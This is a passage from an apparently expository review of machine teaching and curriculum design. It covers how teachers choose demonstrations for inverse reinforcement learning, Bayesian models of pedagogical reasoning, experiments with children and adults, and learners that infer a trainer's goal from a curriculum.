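They tried this on four navigation tasks. In one, dark terrain carried a larger penalty than light terrain, and the algorithm chose a single demonstration that started where the long way round on light terrain was about as good as the short way across the dark. When the demonstrations started in random places, the learner needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

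Counting vectors can go wrong when there is a tie. If the grass penalty is exactly 4 and the teacher shows both routes in a task with k = 4, the learner can work out the penalty exactly. But none of the random vectors is likely to have exactly that ratio, so the count drops to zero and the algorithm stops, even if the learner still knows nothing about mud. Brown and Niekum, who pointed this out, avoid counting altogether:

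1. Work out the teacher's best behaviour in every situation.
2. List all the inequalities that this behaviour implies.
3. Remove the redundant ones. (If the penalty is at least 3, there is no need to show that it is at least 2.)
4. For each possible demonstration, note which of the remaining inequalities it would establish.
5. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most, then the one that adds the most of those still missing, and continue until none is missing.

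Computer scientists call this a set-cover problem, where the aim is to cover everything on a list with as few sets as possible. The starting point also matters a great deal. In a grid with five white cells and one grey cell, a demonstration from one start shows only that grey is no better than white. The same teacher's route from the top right corner, where avoiding the grey cell takes two extra steps, shows that grey is at least 2.5 times as bad as white.

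Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight kinds of terrain. Each demonstration was a single action.

| How the teacher chose | Actions shown | Learner's wrong actions | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% | negligible |
| Counting, with ten million vectors | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Set cover, redundant inequalities included | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 seconds |
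| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 seconds |

With about the same number of demonstrations, set cover led to about one-fifteenth as many errors as random choice. The counting method had worked well on Cakmak and Lopes's three-feature maps but stopped too early on these.

Larian and colleagues apply the same idea to whole environments. Their algorithm first picks environments that together make all the inequalities available, then picks feedback within them. They ran it on 50 plain grids and 50 grids with lava, and held back ten of each for testing. The learner performed perfectly in the unseen plain grids and almost perfectly in those with lava, but it had clear losses when given the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen places. When the feedback was demonstrations, the algorithm used only four to six environments on average.

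### Adapting to the learner

Set cover fixes all the demonstrations in advance, but a driving instructor would watch the student and choose exercises accordingly. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) simulated such an instructor in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward function deducted 10 points for hitting a pedestrian, 5 for hitting a car, 1 for hitting a stone, 1 for using a carpool lane and 0.5 for driving on grass. After every five demonstrations, the teacher tested the learner on each road, estimated how much less reward it earned than the teacher, and chose the road with the largest gap.

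When the learner had already trained on roads with cars and stones, the teacher mostly chose roads that introduced grass, pedestrians or the reserved lane. Over ten runs, the learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations. The teacher showed grass often, even though it had the smallest penalty, because the learner had not yet learned to avoid it. A learner that assumed more frequent topics were more important would have overestimated the importance of grass.

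The task with the largest gap isn't always the most informative. Suppose the true grass penalty is 4.5, the learner believes it is 9.5, and detours of every length are available. The learner wrongly takes the detour whenever k is between 5 and 9, and loses the most at k = 9. This teacher would demonstrate k = 9, which shows only that the penalty is at most 9, whereas k = 5 would have shown that it is at most 5. But a learner that knew the teacher's rule could infer something before the demonstration began. If it had been underestimating the penalty, its largest loss would have been at k = 10 or more, so the choice of k = 9 means it is overestimating.

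The strategy can also get stuck. In another experiment, using the reserved lane earned 1 point, but using it when police were present lost 5 points. One learner could only add up a separate score for each feature, so it couldn't represent this exception. The gap on that road stayed large, so the teacher kept choosing that road, and the learner ended up worse overall than one that received random demonstrations. A learner with a more flexible reward function didn't have this problem.

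The teacher in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) needs to know how it and the learner would behave, but not the reward function. A demonstration's difficulty for an agent is one divided by the probability that the agent would act that way. The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest ratio of learner difficulty to teacher difficulty. If the teacher would take a route 90 percent of the time and the learner 10 percent, the difficulties are about 1.1 and 10, and the ratio is 9. If both would take it 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.

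Yengera and colleagues prove that for one standard type of learner, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), even if the teacher doesn't know how the learner updates. In a similar driving simulator, their teacher did better than random choice and set cover, and about as well as the teacher that used reward gaps. It also went back to roads the learner had mastered if the learner's driving on them got worse.

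This rule favours tasks that are hard for the learner, whereas most curricula start with easy ones. It probably works because a demonstration includes the right answer. A learner that had to find the answer by trial and error might learn nothing from a task that was too hard.

### Tasks on which goals disagree

A demonstration can only rule out goals that would have led to different behaviour. In the lava grids, Larian and colleagues also taught the agent by telling it which of two routes was better. Random pairs of routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons revealed little about the lava penalty, which was the largest. Emergency stops are in theory a weaker kind of feedback, but they worked better because they tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava.

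A proxy goal fits the training tasks but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. A distinguishing task is one where the two goals require different behaviour. If the intended grass penalty is 4.2 and the proxy is 10, the distinguishing tasks have detours of 5 to 9 steps. If most detours in real life take 20 steps or more, a curriculum of typical walks might include none of these tasks.

Teachers can look for distinguishing tasks only if they have some idea of what the proxy goals might be. All the selection algorithms above start with a fixed description of what the reward might depend on. If the learner might also care about shade, and shade isn't in that description, the algorithm won't select for tasks that separate shade from grass.

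Close decisions are also where demonstrators make the most mistakes. In a common model of human error, the odds of choosing the better of two routes are e<sup>βΔ</sup> to 1, where Δ is the difference in reward and β is how reliable the person is. With β = 1 and a grass penalty of 4, a walker would take the wrong route about 27 percent of the time at k = 3, about 5 percent at k = 1 and practically never at k = 50. Brown and Niekum's guarantee assumes demonstrations without errors. A teacher working with a human demonstrator would have to repeat the closest decisions or use slightly less informative ones.

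## How do learners reason from a teacher's choices to what is being taught?

The teachers in the previous section chose tasks carefully, but their learners took each demonstration at face value. A pedagogical learner would also ask why the teacher chose it. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the two sides of this with a pair of equations. The teacher knows the correct hypothesis, h, and prefers examples, d, that would raise the learner's belief in it:

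P<sub>teacher</sub>(d | h) ∝ P<sub>learner</sub>(h | d)<sup>α</sup>

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the sum of all the values gives its probability. The number α measures how choosy the teacher is. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the true examples. At α = 1, the teacher is twice as likely to pick an example that would make the learner twice as confident of the truth. As α grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the best example.

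The learner knows how the teacher chooses and uses those probabilities as its likelihood, together with its prior belief P(h):

P<sub>learner</sub>(h | d) ∝ P<sub>teacher</sub>(d | h) · P(h)

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a literal learner, work out what a teacher would show it, then what a learner who expects such teaching would conclude, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

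### Two cases worked by hand

In the earlier example, Bob pressed both buttons on a box and a light came on. Suppose the learner considers three explanations equally likely: button A turns on the light, button B does, or both are needed. Suppose also that Bob only gives demonstrations in which the light comes on.

1. After seeing Bob press both buttons, a literal learner gives each explanation a probability of 1/3. If Bob had pressed only A, the learner would have been certain that A works the light.
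2. Take a teacher with α = 1 whose box needs only A. Pressing A would give the learner a belief of 1 in the truth, and pressing both would give it 1/3. The teacher therefore presses both with probability (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. If the box needs both buttons, the teacher has to press both.
3. A learner who expects this teacher and sees both buttons pressed believes that the light needs both with probability 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

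In *Learning from others*, Shafto and colleagues compare this with a case where Bob only wants the light on. If A alone were enough, he would be equally likely to press A or both, and the same goes for B. The learner's belief that both are needed would then be 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. Bob's wish to teach raises it to 2/3, and further rounds raise it higher.

| Round of reasoning | Chance that a teacher who needs only A presses both | Learner's belief that the light needs both |
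| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal learner | not considered | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1/31 | 0.94 |

The belief approaches 1 but gets there slowly. A choosier teacher speeds it up. With α = 2, the first round already gives 0.83.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths work through a slightly larger case, which amounts to this. A shop opens on one or more consecutive days from Friday to Sunday, and a friend tells a learner about two of the three days, saying that it is open on Friday and closed on Sunday. A learner who takes this literally can't tell whether the shop opens on Saturday. But if it were closed on Saturday, the friend could have settled the matter by saying so, and would have mentioned Friday and Sunday only 20 percent of the time. If it is open on Saturday, no two days settle the matter, so the friend would mention each pair a third of the time.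 After one round of this reasoning, the learner's belief that the shop opens on Saturday is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5), or 62.5 percent. After two rounds it is 69 percent, and with further rounds it approaches 100 percent.

The equations can have several solutions. For the café that opens for two consecutive seasons, one solution is for the teacher to name the opening season, and another is to name the closing season. But a learner that starts from the literal meaning of "open in spring" considers two cafés equally likely, so the teacher has no reason to prefer either season, and further rounds of reasoning change nothing. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths start from random sampling, which always leads to a single solution. Here, that starting point also rules out a convention that the teacher and learner could not have worked out separately.

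### How adults choose and read examples

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a rectangle game. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help a learner find it, and the computer shows whether each point is inside or outside. Under the model, the best two inside points are opposite corners, because a learner who expects corners can draw the tightest rectangle around them. The best outside points are close to the rectangle's edge.

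The 18 students who played the teacher did roughly this. After correcting for area, 87 percent of their inside points were in the corners, and 97 percent of their outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Students who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Students in a third group, who picked their own points, did not.

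*Pedagogical learning* cites this game as evidence that learners do worse with helpful points if they think the points are random. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because it measured where the points fell within each guessed rectangle, not how accurate the guess was. Members of the third group had also chosen the points themselves, so they differed from the other groups in more than their beliefs.

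A second experiment by Shafto and colleagues separates the effect of the examples learners see from the effect of how they think those examples were chosen. The researchers made 27 cards called "widgets", each with a line on it, mostly of medium length. They asked 28 people to pick three cards that would teach somebody how long the lines on widgets are. Nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one. Another 84 people saw three cards and judged which other lines could belong to widgets. Some saw cards that a teacher had picked, and others saw random ones. Independently, the researchers told some of them that a teacher had picked the cards and told the others that the cards were random.

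People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind of cards they saw. This makes sense because a teacher's shortest and longest examples probably mark the ends of the range, while random examples probably miss them. Only the story about who chose the cards could have led people to accept different ranges, so the result is direct evidence that people reason about the teacher.

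A third experiment shows that repeating an example can be informative. Suppose switching on part 1 of a device also switches on parts 2 and 3, and the teacher demonstrates this twice. Part 1 may control both of the others, or it may control part 2, which controls part 3. A teacher who wanted to teach the second arrangement would probably have used the second demonstration to switch on part 2 instead. Students who thought a teacher had chosen the demonstrations favoured the first explanation, but those who thought somebody had been experimenting with the device showed no clear preference.

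This kind of reasoning seems to take practice. The experiment had four cases in which a teacher's intentions should have changed the answer. Students who had first played the teacher showed the predicted pattern in all four, but those who had only played the learner showed it in two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught may remember which examples they would have used, and so avoid working through the whole recursion.

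### Teaching a rule about text

Rectangles and lines are simple enough that the model can list every possible lesson. *Pedagogical learning* tried something harder. Ouyang and Frank asked 39 people, most of whom had no programming experience, to write examples that would teach a friend four rules about strings of characters:

- The string is made up entirely of the letter a, at least three times.
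- The string is exactly five digits.
- The string ends in s.
- The string begins and ends with square brackets.

Participants could write as many examples as they liked, and wrote between 1 and 13 for each rule. About 6.6 percent of the labels were wrong. As with the rectangles, the strings that broke a rule often only just broke it. To measure how much people put related strings together, the researchers grouped strings that were at most two edits apart. Lessons averaged 3.27 groups, compared with about 5 for randomly shuffled strings. Groups usually stayed together in the list and began with a string that fitted the rule, in 102 cases out of 130.

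To test whether a machine could use this, Ouyang and Frank built a literal learner, a teacher that writes lessons for it, and a pedagogical learner that assumes its lessons come from that teacher. They stopped after one round of this reasoning. They also changed the basic model so that the teacher preferred short lessons and the learner allowed for some wrong labels. Since nobody can list every lesson a person might write, the pedagogical learner compared the lesson it saw with ones people had written, including new ones for the alternative rules.

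The learners chose between only three rules each time, which made the problem easier. For the five-digit rule, the alternatives were "any five characters" and "any number of digits". The pedagogical learner generally did better than the literal learner. In one of the most favourable settings, it gave the correct rule a probability of about 0.8, while the literal learner gave it 0.25.

A literal learner can score below the 0.33 that guessing would have scored, because it starts out favouring shorter rules and some of the correct rules are longer than their rivals. For example, "begins and ends with brackets" is longer in the researchers' notation than "begins with a bracket", and every string that fits the longer rule also fits the shorter one. A pedagogical learner would notice that a teacher of the shorter rule had no reason to keep choosing strings that also end with a bracket.

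The advantage disappeared when α was 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues had used in all their experiments. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may be more selective than this value implies. Their pedagogical learner also did not use the order of the examples, even though the teachers had arranged them systematically. The result therefore shows that knowing how a teacher selects examples helps a learner, but not how much more the learner could get from their order.

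### What children conclude from a lesson that stops

A teacher's omissions can be informative too. Suppose a toy has one or two functions, and a teacher demonstrates one and stops. A literal learner would still consider both possibilities equally likely. In the calculation in *Learning from others*, a teacher would demonstrate just one function 60 percent of the time if the toy had one, and 27 percent of the time if it had two (the model also allows a teacher to show nothing). After one round of this reasoning, the learner's belief that the toy has only one function rises from 50 to 69 percent, and more rounds strengthen it.

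Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this on 85 preschoolers at a science museum. Their toy was a tangle of plastic pipes with four hidden functions: it could squeak, light up, play notes and show a child's face in a mirror. In the teaching condition, the experimenter said she would show the child how the toy worked, made it squeak twice, and left the child to play. In a second, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to do something. In a third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and in a fourth, she demonstrated nothing.

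| What the child saw | Other functions found, out of 3 | Kinds of action tried | Seconds of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A complete lesson | 0.72 | 4.00 | 119 |
| An interrupted lesson | 1.30 | 5.30 | 180 |
| An accidental discovery | 1.20 | 5.90 | 133 |
| No demonstration | 1.15 | 6.15 | 206 |

Children who had a complete lesson found fewer of the other functions. They also spent 68 percent of their playtime on the squeaker, compared with 53 percent after the interrupted lesson and 38 percent after the accident. They tried fewer things even within the first minute, so stopping sooner does not fully explain the difference.

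The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison. Children in that condition received the same attention and demonstration as those given the complete lesson, but they had reason to think the lesson was unfinished. A general tendency to copy friendly adults wouldn't explain why they explored more. However, the statistical test compared the complete lesson with the other three conditions combined, so the evidence for this particular difference is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern.

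In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues found that children also explored less after overhearing a lesson meant for another child, but not after one meant for an adult. Teachers choose examples to suit what the pupil already knows. Another child probably knows about as much as the listener, so a function the teacher left out probably doesn't exist. In a lesson for an adult, the teacher may have left a function out because the adult already knew about it.

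These children were wrong about the toy because the teacher had left out three functions. Older children can learn to give less weight to such a teacher's choices, while still treating them as evidence. In *Sins of Omission* (2014), Gweon and colleagues reported that six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher lower for demonstrating only one function of a toy if they knew it had others. Six-year-olds also explored a new toy more widely when its teacher had left out functions of an earlier toy.

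### From an adult's goal to a task, and back

The experiments so far are about facts and rules, but a learner can infer its trainer's goal from a curriculum only if it understands how goals lead to tasks. Carrillo, Asaba and colleagues (2024), in *Young children reason about adults' achievement goals for them*, ran three preregistered studies of this with 40 adults and 80 five- and six-year-olds. The tasks were to trace pictures made of 1, 5 or 21 lines.

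In the first study, adults chose a picture for a child to trace. When the aim was to improve the child's tracing, they mostly chose the medium picture for a five-year-old and the hard one for a ten-year-old. When the aim was a perfect tracing, they mostly chose the easy picture for both. In the second study, children heard an adult's aim and predicted which picture the adult would choose for another child. They expected harder pictures when the adult wanted the child to learn. In the third study, children made similar predictions about what an adult would choose for them.

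The children's predictions were much less precise than the adults' choices. In the second study, they favoured one picture clearly more often than chance in only one of the four situations. They relied mainly on the adult's aim and less on the child's age. *Children understand how adults' achievement goals drive actions* reports two more experiments with 90 adults and 160 children aged five to eight. Children again expected harder tasks from adults who wanted the child to learn, and adults again matched the task more closely to the child's ability.

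In all these studies, the experimenter stated the adult's goal, and the participant predicted or chose the task. No participant had to work out the goal from the task, as a learner would with a curriculum. Doing so requires knowing how goals lead to tasks, but a child who can predict a task from a goal might still never think to reason in the other direction.

The reverse inference is also harder because it depends on what the adult believes about the child. Carrillo and colleagues give the example of a parent choosing a 30-piece jigsaw puzzle. The choice suggests that the parent wants the child to learn if the parent thinks the child can comfortably finish 10 pieces, but to succeed if the parent thinks the child can comfortably finish 30. A child who doesn't know what the parent thinks can't tell from one puzzle which goal the parent has.

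Some evidence suggests that children can reason backwards from what a helper does. In *Young children use offers of help to infer relative task difficulty*, Conine-Nakano, Marie-Rose and colleagues studied what children infer from an offer of help about how hard the task is and how competent the person doing it is. These are two of the things a learner would need to know to interpret a task, but neither is the helper's goal.

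### Building the teacher's intentions into a machine

A machine can use the recursive model if it can list every hypothesis and every example. Wang and colleagues build a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each example. The teacher rescales the columns, then the learner rescales the rows, and they repeat this until the numbers stop changing, which is the same recursion as in the button example.

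One of their examples is a small grid with a possible goal in each top corner. The teacher starts at the bottom, midway between them, and wants to show that the goal is on the left. Moving left or up brings the teacher equally close to that goal, but moving up is also consistent with the goal on the right. If each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, an ordinary demonstrator in their model would move left 44 percent of the time and up 44 percent. The cooperative teacher would move left 53 percent of the time and up 33 percent.

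Wang and colleagues proved that their learner's belief converges on the truth if the teacher and learner use the same table and the teacher knows the learner's starting beliefs. In simulations with 20 hypotheses and 20 examples, the learner was on average more confident of the truth than an ordinary Bayesian learner, both after 5 examples and after 30. When the teacher was slightly wrong about the learner's starting beliefs, the learner did only slightly worse.

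A neural network can't list its hypotheses, because every setting of its weights is a different one. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), therefore changed the training algorithm itself. At each step, the teacher gets a small batch of examples, typically 20, and the learner reports its current outputs on them. The teacher then picks the example that should bring an ordinary learner closest to the target. An ordinary learner would train on this example and ignore the rest of the batch. The teacher-aware learner adds a second adjustment:

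new weights = old weights − η g<sub>chosen</sub> − 2βη<sup>2</sup> (g<sub>chosen</sub> − g<sub>expected</sub>)

Here g is the gradient, which determines how an example would change the weights, and η is the step size. The expected gradient is an average over the batch in which examples count more if the learner thinks a teacher would have chosen them. If the chosen example pushes a weight up by 3 units and the expected push was 1, the learner adds an extra upward push proportional to the difference of 2. β measures how strongly the learner assumes the teacher is selective. At β = 0, the formula becomes ordinary training.

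Yuan and colleagues compared the two learners on regression, image classification and inverse reinforcement learning, among other tasks. The teacher-aware learner improved much faster on every task, even when it could compare the teacher's chosen example with only one rejected example. For image classification, they taught only the last layer of the network, and the teacher and learner used features from different networks.

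The experiments also included human teachers. Each participant saw a five-by-five map of good, bad and neutral tiles, and taught a learner which tiles were good by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. With these teachers, the teacher-aware learner did better than an ordinary learner on all five maps, though not as well as it did with a machine teacher. With a teacher who chose at random, the extra adjustment gave no benefit, because the learner read meaning into random choices.

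The algorithm complicates the earlier distinction between learners that reason about their trainer and learners that are only changed by training. This learner has no beliefs about its trainer beyond a formula its designers wrote, and it learns entirely through changes to its weights. Yet those changes depend on the examples the teacher could have chosen but didn't, which have no effect on an ordinary network.

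*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) comes closest to the problem of inferring a trainer's goal. Suppose a green block and a red block are side by side, a blue block is further away, and the teacher wants to show that blue should be next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block next to the other two, the learner might think it should be next to red. Moving the green block next to the blue one avoids this confusion because it leaves the red block behind.

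Their learner observes a demonstration and calculates how likely it would have been to act the same way under each possible goal. A simulated robot task with three blocks had 35 possible goals. During its own training, the teacher earned an extra reward whenever it achieved a goal and could infer that goal from its own movements, so it learned to avoid ambiguous movements. The learner received a similar reward for recognizing its own goals. Together, these changes led to faster learning and fewer misunderstandings, especially when the learner had few demonstrations.

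This learner infers the goal from what it would have been trying to do if it had made the teacher's movements. This works well as long as the teacher acts much as the learner would. The learner doesn't work out why the teacher chose one demonstration over another. It also gets more help than a curriculum normally provides, because the teacher tells it after each guess whether it has identified the right goal.

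## Do human trainers choose tasks that give away their goal?

Asking why a trainer chose a task is useful only if real trainers have reasons that a learner could guess. There is little evidence on whether they do. In 2020, Narvekar and colleagues found very little research on how people design curricula.

### Starting with the obvious cases

Theories of teaching differ even on how to teach a cutoff on a line. The smallest teaching set, as with the sensor readings earlier, is one example just below the cutoff and one just above it. Advice on curricula is usually to start with clear cases and work towards doubtful ones. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested which approach people use.

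In one study, 31 people tried to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first laid photographs of things such as food, furniture and animals along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then showed the robot one photograph at a time and gave its label, using as few photographs as they thought necessary. About half could say anything they liked about the object, while the rest could only give the label. Participants didn't know that the robot, whose gaze followed movement in the room, was learning nothing.

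Twenty participants began with the object they had rated most graspable, and six with the least graspable. The other five began somewhere else, but nobody began near the point where their own labels changed. When the researchers asked why, most said they had wanted to start with clear examples. The average lesson used about eight cards. Khan and colleagues sorted the lessons into three strategies:

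| Strategy | What the teacher did | Free to talk | Labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme | Started with the ends of the ruler and worked inwards | 6 | 8 |
| Linear | Moved along the ruler in one direction | 7 | 7 |
| Positive-only | Showed only graspable objects | 3 | 0 |

The researchers used a rough rule to sort the lessons that included both labels. A lesson counted as extreme if its first two cards had different labels and as linear if they had the same label, except for two lessons that the researchers assigned by hand. They also report that in the extreme lessons, the gap between the innermost graspable and non-graspable examples shrank over time. Only the speed at which it shrank is informative, because the gap can't grow, whatever cards the teacher shows.

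The three people who showed only graspable objects also told the robot why the objects were graspable, so they may have felt negative examples were unnecessary. With so few people, this could be a coincidence. If those three would have taught the same way in either group, there was about a one in eight chance that all of them would end up in the talking group.

### Why the clearest examples might be the best

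Khan and colleagues suggest that people start with extremes because they assume the robot detects many features of each object. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, gives the example of a squirrel, which is somewhat graspable but also shy, brown, cute and found in Belgium. A robot shown a squirrel and a sofa can't determine which of their differences matters.

In their model, each object has d features with values between 0 and 1. The label depends only on the first feature and changes when that feature crosses 1/2. The learner considers rules that put a cutoff on a single feature. It picks a rule at random from those that fit the examples so far, and keeps that rule until an example contradicts it.

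Suppose the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b on the feature that matters. Any cutoff between b and a fits both examples. On each of the other features, any cutoff between the two objects' values also fits. The total length of these other intervals, c, measures how many wrong hypotheses still fit. Two random values lie a third of the range apart on average, so with d features, c is about (d − 1)/3.

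A rule about an irrelevant feature gives the wrong label half the time. A rule about the right feature is wrong only for objects between its cutoff and the true one. The learner's expected error is therefore:

R = [(1/2 − b)<sup>2</sup> + (a − 1/2)<sup>2</sup> + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

If a and b are very close together, few rules about the right feature survive, so the learner nearly always picks a rule about the wrong one. If they are far apart, it picks the right feature more often but may put the cutoff in the wrong place. The best compromise is b = 1 − a, with

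a = (√(c<sup>2</sup> + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

With 10 features, c averages 3 and the best positive example, a, is at 0.94, close to the end of the scale. With 100 features, a is at 0.99. With only one feature, c is zero and a is 1/2, so the teacher should start at the boundary.

Even the best opening pair, which the theorem identifies, doesn't help this learner much. With 10 features, a pair at the boundary leaves its error rate at 50 percent, the same as guessing, and the best pair lowers it to 44 percent. With 100 features, the best pair lowers it only to 49 percent.

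Most of the improvement comes from later examples. One positive and one negative example differ on practically every feature, so every feature could explain the labels. With two of each, the chance that a given irrelevant feature still separates them is one in three. With three of each it is one in ten, and with four of each one in 35. As wrong features drop out, the main remaining question is where the cutoff lies, and examples close to it become more useful. For 10 features, putting the average value of c into the formula gives:

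| Examples shown | Average c | Best place for the latest positive example | Learner's expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 32% |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.55 | 5% |

Khan and colleagues found that curves like this resembled the pace of the human lessons for some values of d. This is weak support, because nobody knows how many features the teachers had in mind. A better test is whether teachers start at the boundary when there is only one feature, as predicted. Zhu reports that 56 percent of people did so in a follow-up task of this kind, which used lines.

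The theorem also assumes that the teacher ignores the irrelevant features. Zhu points out that a teacher who found two objects differing only in graspability would need only those two. A fixed set of photographs is unlikely to contain such a pair, but people who write their own examples can create one. This may be why the people who taught rules about text put nearly identical strings side by side.

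A teacher might also avoid the boundary because the learner may not see small differences. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) adds a penalty that rises as the examples get closer together. The best pair then lies slightly apart, with one example on each side of the cutoff. This could explain why teachers avoid the closest cases, but not why so many start with the most graspable object.

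### What an extreme example gives away

A teacher who starts with extremes reveals more about which feature matters than about where the cutoff is. After seeing the two most extreme objects, the literal learner in Khan and colleagues' model with 10 features picks the right feature about a quarter of the time. A pedagogical learner that knew people tend to start with extremes could do much better by looking for a feature on which the two objects lie at opposite ends. There is only a 1 in 200 chance that, of two random values, one falls in the top 5 percent and the other in the bottom 5 percent. With nine irrelevant features, there is a 96 percent chance that none of them separates the two objects this widely.

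The order of a linear lesson could reveal the feature. If a teacher showed eight objects from most to least graspable, any given unrelated feature would have about a one in 20,000 chance of also being perfectly sorted. Khan and colleagues model a learner that uses neither clue, and they do not explain the linear strategy.

But real features are often related, which makes both clues less reliable. Graspable things, for example, tend to be small and light. A toothbrush and a building differ in size as well as graspability, so the proxy goal "small" fits the clearest examples perfectly. A small cactus would distinguish the two goals because it is hard to pick up. Objects that make a teacher hesitate are most likely to separate the goal from its proxies, but nobody in this experiment started with them.

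### A curriculum for a virtual dog

In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2018) studied a goal that combines several concepts. A virtual dog lives in a house with coloured rooms and objects it can push, such as bags and chairs. It receives a written command and acts on its best guess at what the command means, and a simulated trainer rewards or punishes some of its moves. The dog gradually works out the task and what the words mean.

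The final task was "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three objects. The researchers asked people online to prepare the dog for it by choosing tasks in 16 other houses. Participants could choose from 94 combinations of house and command. Some commands mentioned a bag or a yellow room, but the final command wasn't available. Participants designed a curriculum, watched the dog train on it, and then revised it at least once. The researchers excluded 15 people who had rushed or submitted two curricula of one task each. The first and last attempts of the remaining 80 made 160 curricula, averaging 3.4 tasks.

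In 72.5 percent of these curricula, more than half of the commands included a target concept ("bag" or "yellow room"), compared with 55.8 percent of random curricula. This suggests that people prefer tasks that mention parts of the goal, but some of the difference may come from curriculum length. The random set had equal numbers of curricula with one, two, three and four tasks, while the human set had a different mix. The figure for random curricula implies that about 63 percent of random tasks named a target concept. At that rate, more than half of the tasks would name one in 69 percent of random curricula with three tasks, but in only 39 percent of those with two.

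The choice of houses also reflected the goal. People favoured the simplest houses that contained a single target concept, along with complex ones that resembled the final house. These choices could supply missing prerequisites. They could also help when the learner is unsure which concept the teacher is aiming for, a second problem that Taşkesen (2026) describes in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*. In Taşkesen's model, one further signal is enough to identify the target once the learner has the prerequisites.

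The dog needed less feedback to learn the final task after a human-designed curriculum than after a random one or no preparation. But the human-designed curricula required more feedback in total than the random ones, including the feedback given during the curriculum. Participants seem to have followed the instructions' emphasis on helping the dog complete the final task quickly.

### Inferring the goal from what the trainer repeats

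Peng and colleagues then changed the dog's learning algorithm to take advantage of people's preference for target concepts:

1. The dog trains on the curriculum as before, and the program records the concepts in each command.
2. After the last preparatory task, the program finds the concepts that came up most often.
3. The dog enters the final house and receives the final command. What it has learned about the words gives each possible task there a starting probability.
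4. The program multiplies this probability by b for tasks that include the most common concepts, and by b − 0.1 for all other tasks.
5. The dog learns the final task from rewards and punishments as before.

b is (1 + 0.1m)/n, where m is the number of tasks that lack the common concepts and n is the total number of tasks. Suppose the dog can go to any of five rooms, either alone or with one of three objects, which makes 20 possible tasks. If "yellow room" was the most common concept, four tasks include it and 16 don't, so b is (1 + 1.6)/20 = 0.13. If the dog had no idea what the final command meant, each task would start at 5 percent. After the adjustment, each task involving the yellow room has a probability of 13 percent and each of the others 3 percent. The chance that the goal involves the yellow room therefore rises from 20 to 52 percent before the dog moves.

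Peng and colleagues ran the old and new algorithms on the same human curricula, with the tasks in the same order. The only difference was that the new algorithm assumed its trainer had emphasized what mattered, so the comparison directly tests whether a learner can infer a goal from a curriculum. The new algorithm needed significantly less feedback on the final task with each of three simulated trainers: one that was always correct, one that gave wrong feedback 20 percent of the time, and one that gave feedback only when the dog was unsure.

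The test was easy, though. The dog had a complete list of possible tasks, and the final command described the right one in words, so the curriculum only had to help it interpret an instruction. Simulated trainers gave all the feedback. The researchers also tested the algorithm on the same 160 curricula in which they had found the pattern, all of which had the same goal. A fairer test would use new trainers with different goals.

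The adjustment is also the same size whether "yellow room" appeared in every command or in just one more command than "blue room". A Bayesian learner would be much more confident in the first case. It would also allow for trainers who repeat things because they are difficult, as the simulated driving instructor did when it kept showing grass.

The algorithm doesn't use the order of the tasks, which was probably the right choice for this experiment because the order people chose depended partly on how the houses were arranged. An earlier version of the paper, from 2017, reports that half the participants saw the 16 houses arranged from simple to complex, and the other half saw them from complex to simple. The two groups didn't differ significantly in which houses they chose, but they clearly differed in how they ordered them. When the simple houses came first, the most common step from one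 task to the next was to a house with more rooms, but when the complex houses came first, people mostly made other kinds of steps, such as moving to a simpler house.

The web page's layout therefore partly determined the order, and a learner that treated the order as a message from the trainer could have mistaken an effect of the layout for information about the goal. The choice of houses was better evidence of the goal because it stayed much the same under both layouts.

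### Teachers who need instructions

The dog's algorithm accommodates people's habits, whereas Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tried to change them in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*. In their first experiment, people taught a simulated robot to recognize a type of cartoon face, such as an angry face. Each face had 8 or 16 features with two possible values each, and only some of the features determined its type. A face was angry if the outer ends of its brows were raised and its mouth turned down.

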